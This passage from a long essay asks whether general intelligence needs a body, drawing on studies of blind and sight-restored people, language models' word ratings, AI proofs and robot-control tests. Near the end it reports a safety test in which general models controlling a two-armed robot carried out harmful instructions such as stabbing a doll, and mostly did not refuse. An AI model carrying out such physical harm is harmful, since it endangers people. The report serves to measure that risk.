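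Having done an action seems to help people recognise it when the picture is poor, but seems unnecessary when the picture is clear. This is a modest version of the facilitating claim. It also gives some support to Kadambi's group, who used similar dot figures to argue that lacking a body limits AI models. But people born without arms recognised half of the arm actions from the dots alone, so never having done an action makes recognition harder but doesn't prevent it.

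### What blind people know about how things look

People blind from birth know that only the eyes can detect colours, and that orange is closer to red than to blue. This counts against the philosopher John Locke's view that a blind person could never understand colour. He argued that such a person might learn that marigolds are yellow but could take "yellow" to be a texture.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, studied where people's knowledge of how animals look comes from. They gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals, and asked them to sort the cards by shape, skin texture and colour. They then worked out how often people put each pair of animals in the same pile. The blind and sighted groups agreed closely on shape (a correlation of 0.81) and texture (0.77), but much less on colour (0.35).

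This order is surprising if blind people learn about appearance by remembering what sighted people tell them, because colour is the easiest of the three to put into words. When sighted participants described their piles, they agreed far more on the words for colours than on those for shapes. Blind participants did not form a pile of white animals, even though "swans are white" is a simple fact to pass on.

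Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird, for example, can infer that it has feathers and wings. The participants seemed to reason that bats have the skin of a mammal and the shape of a bird. Colour is hard to infer this way, because polar bears, sheep and swans have little in common except being white.

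Inference also misses details. Sighted people grouped hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs together by skin, while blind people grouped them with other land mammals. Both groups knew that elephants are bigger than bears, but *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that only sighted people ranked bears as bigger than cows. The gaps are smaller for things that blind people can handle. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), blind people mimed animals less often than sighted people did, but mimed objects such as a banana just as often.

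Blind people still explore the world with their hands, so studying them can't show what someone would know from words alone. It does show that a person can use language and general knowledge to work out much of what a missing sense would have taught them. The facts they are likely to miss are those that people seldom mention and that can't be inferred from other facts.

The evidence on spatial reasoning is less consistent. *Early visual experience influences haptic cross-sectioning ability* (2026) found that people who lost their sight early did worse at working out the shape of a solid's cross-section by touch. But some earlier studies found that they recognise shapes by touch at least as well as sighted people.

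### Seeing for the first time

Some children are born with cataracts so dense that they see no shapes, and where medical care is poor they may wait years for an operation. Advocates of embodiment cite these cases because the children do not immediately understand what they see after surgery.

In the seventeenth century William Molyneux asked Locke whether a blind person who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would recognise them at once on gaining sight. According to *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, children can't match what they see to what they have felt when tested immediately after the operation. They learn to do it within a few days, and a later study found that they learned even faster. This fits the idea that people have to learn how the senses correspond, though the learning doesn't take a whole childhood.

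*Learning to see after early and extended blindness*, a review, found lasting difficulties with faint contrasts, with combining cues about motion, and with using sight to guide movement. Patients may also struggle with complicated solid shapes and with telling faces apart. They have much less trouble with colour, simple shapes and the movements of living things. On average, patients need letters about ten times as large as people with normal sight do. The size they need depends more on how long they were blind than on how long they have been able to see.

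These lasting problems are evidence that the visual system needs early visual experience. We can learn little about the role of movement from them, because the children had been walking, grabbing things and talking for years before the operation. If a moving body were enough to teach the brain about space, the children should have had less trouble.

Senna, Piller and colleagues (2024), in *Multisensory training improves the development of spatial cognition after sight restoration*, offer better support for a role of movement. They trained people whose sight had been restored late by surgery, using sights and sounds tied to the participants' own body movements, and the participants' sense of space quickly improved. This is good evidence that such practice helps someone who has a body but has lacked one of its senses, and weaker evidence about a learner with neither a body nor its senses.

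### Every test needs an answer

Everyone in these studies had some way of acting on the world. The Milan children could move their eyes and communicate what they wanted, and 15 of the 22 drove powered wheelchairs with a small joystick or a switch. The toddlers with type 2 reached for things and got adults to move whatever they couldn't reach. Blind people walk, touch and talk.

These cases are strong evidence that a child can learn to reason without moving their own limbs or moving around. They are compatible with a much weaker enabling claim, that a child needs some senses and some way of getting a response, even if only by looking and signalling. They also don't count against versions of the constitutive claim that treat a shift of attention as an action, since all of these people could shift their attention.

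Further studies of people are unlikely to settle whether someone could learn without ever acting. Every test requires a response, so a person who had never been able to act in any way, even with their eyes, would fail whether or not they had learned anything. Language models avoid this problem because they can learn from recorded text without acting on anything, and researchers can question them afterwards.

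## What AI systems without bodies know and can do

The first stage of a language model's training is the only one in which it learns purely from recordings. The leading models of late 2026 go through several more stages, and in some of them they act. This makes their successes harder to interpret than those of a model trained only on recordings.

### Learning by prediction, then by trial and error

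In the first stage of training, the network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). The training program then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the word that followed. The usual penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Suppose the passage is "The glass slid off the table and". If the network gives "fell" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61, and if it gives 0.8, the penalty is 0.22. Storing common phrases reduces the penalty for a while, but most passages are new, and the network predicts them better if its internal states represent facts such as that glasses fall and break.

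*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Most leading models now also learn from photographs, charts and screenshots. After this training, people write example answers for the model to imitate and rank the model's own answers, so that further training can favour the better ones.

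After that, the model practises tasks by trial and error, a method called *reinforcement learning*. Suppose it writes 16 different programs for a task that comes with automatic tests, and two of them pass. In a simple version of the method, each attempt scores 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and the training program subtracts the average score, 0.125, from each. It then makes the choices in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.875, and those in the 14 failures slightly less likely, with a weight of 0.125. Over many tasks, this shifts the model towards choices that work.

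Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At this stage of training, a model can run its programs and correct them before it submits an answer, which gives it a perception-action loop and a way to intervene.

Nearly all the material for the first stage of training still comes from people with bodies. A recipe records what somebody did with their hands, and a holiday photograph shows what somebody walked up to and thought worth looking at. Xu and colleagues point out that the people who write and rank answers may also add knowledge that doesn't come from language, but they expect this effect to be small because the method keeps the model close to what it had already learned from text.

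### Predicting how people rate words

In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, Trott asks whether understanding language requires sensorimotor experience. One way to investigate this is to ask people and models the same questions about words.

Xu and colleagues used two sets of human ratings covering about 4,400 English words. In one, people rated the thing each word refers to on how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to picture it was. In the other, they rated how much they experienced it through each of six senses, such as smell, and through actions of five parts of the body, such as the hands or torso. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (OpenAI) and PaLM and Gemini (Google) the same questions. In the first stage of training, GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini also learned from images.

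The models kept replying that they had no body and so couldn't experience a word by sensing or moving. Xu and colleagues therefore changed the question to how much *human beings* experience a word in these ways. The test measures how well a model predicts people's reports, much as someone with no sense of smell might learn to predict which flowers other people find fragrant.

People also disagree with each other about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared the agreement between a model and a person with the agreement between two people. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that agreement was lower between the model and a person.

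| Kind of feature | Examples | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | Pleasantness, size, ease of picturing | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | Sight, smell, touch | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | Actions of the hand, mouth or torso | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Of the four models, only GPT-4 matched people in any comparisons involving the senses or movement. The other three matched people in none of their 33 comparisons of this kind, but did so in 9 of their 21 non-sensorimotor comparisons.

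Training on images seemed to help. The more closely people's ratings of a feature correlated with their ratings of sight, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and this correlation accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM the figure was 26 per cent. Even ratings of touch improved, although neither model had a sense of touch. But GPT-4 was also a newer model, and OpenAI has not published enough about its training to separate the effect of the images from that of other changes.

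Later results suggest that much of the gain could have come without images. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 newer models rate 751 nouns on 14 features. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, while the ratings of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.87. On the five sensory features, the text-only model Llama 3.1 had a correlation of −0.16 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 0.73 with 70 billion. Qwen3 8B, a small text-only model from Alibaba, reached 0.81, while the version that also handles images reached 0.30. So the weakness in sensory ratings that Xu and colleagues found in 2023 models was not a fixed limit of learning from text.

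Movement remains a weakness. On the one movement question in the newer test, correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.69, and larger models did no better than small ones. Xu and colleagues suggested that the older models had the same weakness either because people may seldom describe what their bodies do when they act, which leaves little text to learn from, or because understanding movement words may depend more on having acted oneself.

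If the problem is only that text contains too little information, more information from people should fix it. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o mini further on human ratings of about 2,400 English words. They measured whether words that people rate alike on the senses and movement were also alike in the model's ratings, and this similarity rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on ratings of Dutch words raised it to 0.58 for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's ratings of movement improved from 0.11 to 0.35, so it must already have had some information linking the two.

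The result is weaker evidence about knowledge than it first appears. The model improved far less when Wu and colleagues gave it the sensory information as questions and answers instead of ratings. Before any extra training, its ratings of how much people experience things by sight were practically unrelated to people's own (−0.08), although GPT-4o mini is built to handle images. It probably already had some information about which things people see, so part of what it learned was probably how people use a five-point scale.

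### What comes to mind first

When researchers ask a model for ratings, they name the feature it has to consider. Chlapanis and colleagues also repeated two experiments in which people see an abstract word and list whatever it brings to mind. For "sympathy", a person might write "hug, friends, joy, sun". The researchers sort the answers into categories, such as things people sense or do, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and mere word associations. Then they check whether people and models draw on the same categories for the same words.

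AI models without bodies mostly don't match people's patterns for abstract words. In one experiment, with 293 abstract nouns, no model's pattern correlated with people's above 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 235 abstract words, the figures were 0.37 and 0.92. The models resembled each other far more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people than smaller ones. The models did better on concrete words, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53.

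The first experiment compared human answers from a German study with the models' answers in English, and the difference in language might have lowered the correlation a little. The second experiment did not start from German words and gave almost the same result, so translation can't be the main reason the correlation was low.

Lack of movement is also unlikely to be the reason, because the models mentioned things one senses or does about as often as people did. The models and people differed most on feelings and inner states, which made up 32.5 per cent of people's answers, 13.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 7.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This fits the proposal by Kadambi and colleagues that machines are limited more by having no inner state to regulate than by having no limbs.

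Training a model to be a helpful assistant may produce some of the same effect. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two small models with versions that had only the first stage of training. The earlier versions were somewhat closer to people, with correlations of 0.41 against 0.37 in one pair and 0.45 against 0.36 in the other, and they mentioned inner states more often. Both versions lack a body, so that can't explain the difference between them. The instructions also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6's correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.34 when the prompt told it to write the first things an ordinary person would think of.

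These experiments measure how much a model resembles people, not how intelligent it is. A model could reason well about justice even if it associates the word with "court" and people associate it with anger.

### New mathematics and long tasks

In 1948 Alan Turing listed mathematics among the fields to try with a bodiless brain. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations "blow up", or produce infinite speeds. This solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents, programs that work through a task by themselves, found the proof in 88 hours and that a computer has checked it.

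AI systems have also written proofs of a conjecture about how hard certain quantities are to calculate. The determinant of a two-by-two table of numbers *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* is *ad* − *bc*, and its *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. For bigger tables, both are sums of enormously many terms, but a shortcut makes the determinant easy to calculate. For decades mathematicians suspected that the permanent has no such shortcut, a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and then OpenAI released the AI-written proofs in November 2026, with versions for a program that checks every step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

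Nobody had written these proofs down before, so the models can't have copied them. They may have built on human ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method for Navier–Stokes after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. But human mathematicians build on each other's ideas too, and completing such a proof takes a great deal of abstract reasoning even if the first idea came from someone else.

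Software tasks give a broader measure of ability. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for each of many tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with answers that a computer can check. To finish work of that length, a model has to explore unfamiliar code, try things and recover from mistakes, all without a physical body.

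The same models do worse when nobody can check the answer quickly. METR had them design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. This seems a better explanation than the lack of a body, since judging an argument doesn't take hands or eyes. If so, the models lack informative feedback on such tasks, which they could get without a body.

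### Counting coffee mugs

The models are also unreliable at some tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. In one, the model is given a picture of several coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it is given a picture of a neon sign and has to name the colour of the third letter of each word.

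The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Some of this drop would occur even if mistakes were random, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴).

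Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, though that share depends partly on how many of the questions involve pictures. A more telling result is that letting the models reason for longer helped far less with seeing than with text and symbols. Perhaps a model that has missed a wisp of steam can't recover it by thinking, whereas a person could lean closer and look again.

Models can do something similar with software that enlarges or measures part of a picture, but Kelly and colleagues deliberately tested them without tools. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models such tools for 161 tasks about scientific images. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored almost the same, 60 per cent against 59. We can't tell from comparing two different models how much worse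 either would do without its tools, and many people would struggle with scientific images too.

Tests like these also make models look worse than they are in ordinary use, because their builders select questions that models get wrong. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another set of visual questions that people can answer without special knowledge, was filtered in a similar way to keep it hard for current models. A score of 96 to 98 per cent is high for questions chosen this way.

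Still, it is odd that systems that can prove VP ≠ VNP miscount mugs at all. Brooks's argument from evolution predicts that seeing is harder for machines than reasoning, and that they would need to master seeing first. The models learned to do advanced mathematics while their vision was still unreliable, which is good evidence against the second prediction.

### Borrowed experience

One explanation for these results is that abstract intelligence needs no bodily experience. Another is that the models draw on the bodily experience of people who wrote down what they had seen, touched and done. Xu and colleagues mention the idea that language acts as a surrogate "body" for a model, much as blind people learn about colour through language.

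If models borrow their knowledge from what people report, they should be weakest at whatever people seldom put into words. The movement ratings fit this, and so do the details of animals' appearance that blind people miss. More reports from people should also narrow the gaps without a body, as happened when Wu and colleagues added a few thousand ratings. A larger network should learn more from the same kind of text, which would explain why the sensory ratings improved with model size.

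If abstract intelligence needs no bodily experience, a model's knowledge of bodies should have little to do with its ability to reason. The ratings that Chlapanis and colleagues collected provide some evidence for this. On the movement question, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models they tested, had a correlation of only 0.12 with people, while Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller and generally weaker model, had the highest, at 0.69. One question is not enough for a firm conclusion, but the result is consistent with that of the children with spinal muscular atrophy in Milan, whose ability to move had practically no correlation with their IQ.

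Both explanations may be right, but about different abilities. Borrowing explains well how a model knows that roses smell, but it is much less clear that a proof about permanents draws on anyone's experience of smelling or walking. A defender of the borrowing explanation could reply that the proof does so indirectly, because human mathematics grew out of counting objects and measuring land.

An experiment could test whether a language model's abstract reasoning depends on bodily experience borrowed from human writing. Researchers would remove every description of sensing and moving from the training text, train a model on the rest, and give it mathematics problems. They would compare it with a second model trained on text with the same amount removed at random. The first model should do much worse than the second if its reasoning depends on borrowed experience, and about equally well if it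 doesn't. The experiment would be hard to carry out because bodily language is everywhere, even in mathematics, where curves fall and values approach a limit.

Game-playing programs come closer to such a test than language models do. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and became stronger than the best earlier programs. This shows that a machine can acquire at least a narrow abstract skill without second-hand experience, but playing board games is a long way from general intelligence.

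A model that borrows its knowledge from people might also be limited to what people have recorded. This limit does not seem to hold in mathematics and programming, because a model can try something, have a computer check it and learn from the result. It should hold for physical facts that nobody knows yet, such as how a new kind of packaging tears. To learn this, a model would need its own instruments, or a person to tear the packaging and describe what happened.

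Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that language models need, and Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that learning from language alone is inefficient. Some of the difference must have other causes, because children inherit a brain that evolution has prepared for the task, and no child learns as many subjects as a language model does. But the amount of text that models need still supports the claim that bodies help learning without being necessary for it.

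Even if everything the models have learned about the physical world comes from people, they show that a system can acquire a great deal of abstract ability without a body of its own. That information may not be enough for physical skill, because a model that can describe perfectly how to pick up a mug could still drop it. Researchers can test this by connecting a model to a robot.

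## What happens when language models control robots

Connecting a model that learned from text and pictures to a robot it has never controlled tests whether physical competence requires bodily experience. If it does, the model should fail, but if general ability carries over to bodies, the model should adapt after a few mistakes, as people do with an unfamiliar car.

A language model's clear success at controlling a robot would be strong evidence against the claim that a system needs a body of its own to become physically competent, although a defender of the claim could still say that the model got its competence from people who wrote about moving things. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have misread the camera image, not known how wide the robot is or responded too slowly, or the robot might have had a weak gripper. A person would also fail if they had to balance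 a robot by typing a number for each motor, so the most useful tests give people the same controls as the model.

These tests measure physical skill. A failure shows a lack of general intelligence only if the definition of general intelligence includes physical skill, as Gopalakrishnan's does. The children with spinal muscular atrophy in Milan reasoned well, although they could not have carried a cup across a room either.

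### From motor torques to "walk forward"

A model can command a robot at several levels, which differ in how much of the work something else does.

| Level of command | What the model produces | What does the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Motor torques | A turning force for each joint, many times a second | Nothing |
| Gripper movements | The next position of the robot's hand | A standard calculation of the joint angles, called *inverse kinematics* |
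| Written controller | A program that reads the sensors and drives the motors | The program, which runs without waiting for the model |
| Newly trained controller | A reward and a training set-up | A small neural network that learns by trial and error in simulation |
| Ready-made controller | "Walk forward at half a metre a second" | A neural network that can already walk or grasp |

A language model that controls motor torques directly has to deal with the physics of a particular body, whereas one that uses a ready-made controller mostly has to decide where to go and when to stop. But the controller has usually been trained in a simulated or real body, so a defender of embodiment can fairly say that the whole system has had bodily experience even if the language model has not.

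### Passing the butter

In October 2025 the leading models were poor at simple errands, even when they could control a robot with high-level commands. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) connected six models to a small wheeled robot with a camera and a map, and tested them on six tasks involved in delivering butter. The models sent commands such as "drive", "rotate" and "go to this point on the map". Each model tried each of the six tasks five times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts. Three people who steered the same robot using a web page averaged 95 per cent, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

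Since people could do the tasks with this robot, its hardware can't explain the gap. Some of the failures had little to do with bodies. In one task, the robot had to go to a person's place on the map, notice that the person had moved and ask where they were. The people steering it always did this, but no model did. Other failures were spatial. When each drive was limited to four metres, the models kept choosing points on a straight line to the goal, regardless of the walls in between. While trying to get a better look at a grocery bag, Claude Opus 4.1 turned the robot too far one way and then the other, said "I'm lost!" and gave up.

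Sharrock and colleagues also tested a version of Gemini that Google had trained further to reason about physical spaces. It succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts (27 per cent), against 12 of 30 for the other version, so the training brought no visible gain. This is weak evidence that the training doesn't help, though, because the difference could easily be chance. Google may also have built the specialised version on a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, since the two responded at about the same speed.

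### Programming a robot dog

In August 2025 Anthropic asked two teams of its employees, none of them robotics experts, to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude and the other had only the internet. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. By the middle of 2026, models had become much better at writing software for robots.

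In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 most of the same tasks. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands, but did not otherwise help. The model took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

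These tasks, such as connecting to the robot's camera and detecting the ball, mostly tested programming. In the last and harder task, Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the start, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. People using a hand-held controller had managed this by nudging the ball and correcting whenever it rolled off course. The volunteers who tried to write a program to do it had also failed, while a researcher with more robotics experience succeeded. So on this task the model was about as good as beginners at programming the robot, and worse than people who could watch the ball and react.

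Anthropic's *Project Pilot* found a similar pattern with a flying drone that had to find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs, which made Butter-Bench, split the job into five programming tasks. Its staff wrote programs with AI help to set the standard for each task. Of 15 models, Claude Fable 5 did best. It reached the standard on four tasks in at least one of ten runs, and on three tasks on average. It failed at the fifth, turning video of the office into a three-dimensional model, where the best score was about 47 per cent of the standard. On the real drone, its program followed a person more closely than the staff's program did, but it flew the drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

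### How much the level of command matters

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested how well models from several companies could control robots at different levels of command, mostly in simulation. In one set of tests, a robot arm had to do 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models controlled the gripper's movements directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, did best. The newer models often reached and touched the right object before failing.

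Berman and colleagues then added a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a network trained on recordings of robots to turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. The VLA proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. All the language models succeeded far more often with the VLA than without it, but less often than the VLA alone, because they overrode good proposals. On three new tasks that the VLA could never do by itself, some of the newer models succeeded at least occasionally, and Mythos Preview solved a substantial share.

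Legged robots were harder to control. No model ever got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. The best models wrote controllers that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. When a ready-made network controlled the walking, Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 across eleven tests of navigation and spatial memory.

Models without bodily skill would be expected to depend on ready-made parts in this way, but people don't deliberately choose the force of each muscle either. Someone who decides to cross a room leaves the details to parts of the nervous system that learned them long ago, and would probably do badly if they had to specify the torque at each joint.

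Models that write their own programs also do better with ready-made commands. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, had 12 models write programs for seven robot-arm tasks in simulation. The models succeeded less often as the researchers took away commands that combined seeing, geometry and movement, and gave them the elementary functions that human programmers use instead. With those functions, no model matched human-written programs, which succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time. The people had an advantage, though, because they could debug their programs, while the models got one try.

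Fu and colleagues then built a system called CaP-Agent0 that let models try again, read a description of what had changed in the scene and reuse functions from earlier successful programs. It equalled or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks, using only basic functions and no further training.

The researchers also compared CaP-Agent0 with three VLAs, which is the most direct test here of whether general ability transfers better than recorded robot experience. When they changed an instruction to involve a different object, such as the frying pan instead of the coffee pot, the VLAs succeeded in at most 1 per cent of attempts and CaP-Agent0 in 14 to 18 per cent. When they swapped the objects' positions, the best VLA succeeded in 17 to 38 per cent and CaP-Agent0 in 12 to 26 per cent. All of these rates are low, but the VLAs could do little beyond the particular tasks they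 had learned from their recordings.

### Why the robots fail

Perception is no longer the main problem for the best models. When Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with written descriptions from another model, older Claude models improved, which suggests that they had been reading the images badly. Newer ones did slightly worse, so they were getting something from the images that the descriptions left out. Models still make perceptual mistakes. In a test with a real four-legged robot, Grok 4.1 Fast had to find a table, mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table, and charged at the door until somebody stopped the robot.

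**Knowledge of the body** is a bigger weakness. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Meta, separated it from motor control. Every half second, a model chose an action for a simulated human figure, such as stepping, turning or sitting down, and another network carried out the movement and kept the figure balanced. The model had to find a piece of furniture, walk up to it and, if it was a bed, couch or toilet, sit on it. The best of nine models, Gemini 3.1, sat on the target in only 16.8 per cent of attempts.

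Gemini 3.1 rarely failed to recognise the target, which came into view in 69.9 per cent of episodes and which the model reported in 64.9 per cent. But across all nine models, the figure failed to stop next to the target in 68 per cent of the episodes in which the model had found it. Some models stopped the figure too early, and others kept it walking after it had arrived. Of the figures that reached a seat, 71 per cent failed to sit on it, most often because they sat down where there was no seat.

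Siyao and colleagues conclude that the models lack "embodied self-awareness" because they learned to describe scenes and not to feel their own actions. But the models received only camera images and a written record of earlier steps, with no signals from the joints or from collisions. People get this information from their muscles, skin and inner ears. The study compares the models only with each other, not with people given the same narrow view, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from the missing signals.

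Three results suggest that the models struggled in large part because they lacked information. In the tests by Berman and colleagues, every model navigated better when told which way the robot was facing. Mythos Preview's success on ten arm tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent when it could move a marker over the gripper's camera image to learn what was there and how far away it was. In Butter-Bench, models drove the robot down stairs until the researchers told them that it had wheels. Sharrock and colleagues point out that nobody could list every such fact about a more complicated robot, so a model would need to learn some of them itself.

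In a small study, a language model seemed to understand quite well what its movements did. In *Embodied GPT-5.1* (Spinelli and Martins, 2026), GPT-5.1 drove a wheeled robot towards a toy penguin, using one low-resolution picture per move. In one run the robot advanced so far that the penguin, which had been on the left, disappeared from the picture. The model inferred that the penguin must now be further to the left and turned that way. This is a simple case of working out how one's own movement changes what one sees. When told to knock the penguin over, the model hit it, reversed to look, saw that it was still standing and hit it again.

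The robot touched the penguin in four of five attempts and knocked it over in two. Spinelli and Martins argue that this challenges the view that such intelligence requires a body. The result does challenge that view, but it comes from a handful of runs with one model. In the run described above, the model later lost the penguin and chased a different one in the background. Spinelli and Martins also assume that GPT-5.1 had no robot data in its training, which outsiders can't check.

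Language models send commands too slowly for some robot tasks, however good their decisions are. According to Berman and colleagues, balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. A model that skips lengthy reasoning sends one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A humanoid can be approximated as an upright stick that pivots at the ankles, with its weight 70 centimetres above them. If nothing corrects it, a small tilt grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(0.7 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 0.27 seconds. A robot that starts at rest, a hundredth of a degree off vertical, leans by ten degrees after about two seconds, before the next command arrives.

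A legged robot can fall over while it waits for a model's next command, unlike an arm fixed to a table. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while the model worked out each command for the legged robots, so those scores show what a much faster model could do. In practice, a model can avoid this problem by writing a controller or using an existing one.

Hardware also causes some failures, and the best check is whether a person can do the task with the same robot. The robot dog could bring back the beach ball when a person held the controller, so its body was good enough for the task. Hardware did contribute to the penguin robot's one failure to touch its target, because it got stuck against a table leg and had no touch sensors to detect this.

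### Learning an unfamiliar robot

How much a model improves with practice is a fairer test of whether it can adapt than its first attempt. The carried kittens also failed at first, but learned to guide themselves by sight within two days.

Berman and colleagues found that newer Claude models were mostly no better than older ones on their first attempts at simple control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, but improved much more over later attempts. In another test, a model saw a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to write out all the robot's movements in advance. Models generally struggled without practice, but Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, and even small models eventually learned the course. On a longer course, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 failed every time, even after twenty practice runs. They had learned a sequence of movements for one corridor rather than how the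 robot moves in general.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a test better suited to this question. A model practises each of ten household and industrial tasks five times with a simulated humanoid and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then has to do the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, so a model that had only memorised a sequence of movements should fail.

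### Models released since September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The announcement showed it operating computers and building detailed 3D models, and people wondered whether it could also control robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with very good results after five iterations. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes another demonstration, in which Astra watched a video of a person doing a new task and then did it with a robot arm on the first attempt. These are single demonstrations that people chose to publish, so they show what the model can do but not how often it succeeds.

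The results of tests that count failures are also impressive, but more uneven. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, 虎嗅网 reports, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. It chose where the gripper should go, and inverse kinematics calculated the joint movements. When it had to control a walking four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, it lasted only five seconds.

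According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), the testing organisation Robocurve compared Astra with other models on a real two-armed robot. It gave them harmful instructions, such as stabbing a doll, to test whether they would refuse. Astra succeeded in 62 per cent of its attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 34 per cent, though it refused a fifth of the instructions. MolmoAct2, a VLA trained for robots, never refused but succeeded in only 6 per cent. The general models were therefore more skilful on these tasks than a model with far more robot experience, although MolmoAct2 might have done better on tasks closer to its training.

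Results with Astra also weaken the rule that models need high-level commands. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a test by the data company Toloka in which Astra steered a two-armed robot from camera images. Astra picked the right object in 90 per cent of attempts, compared with 30 per cent for conventional control software. On an easier test, where Astra chose among preset motions from text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25 per cent of attempts. Preset motions help a model that can't work out its own movements, but they may limit a more capable one. Toropov had to adjust for Astra's slow responses, and each attempt cost about five dollars.

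### Users of robots, or five years behind

Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that language models may come to use robots as they already use calculators and web browsers. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) describes the model as a puppeteer that runs in a data centre and is not tuned to any particular robot. A robot would need only an internet connection and software that lets the model read its sensors and send it commands. If this works, the ability to control robots could spread much faster than if engineers had to build a separate control system for each machine. Isola concedes that robots controlled by language models still perform far worse than dedicated systems, and that slow responses and unreliability limit them for now.

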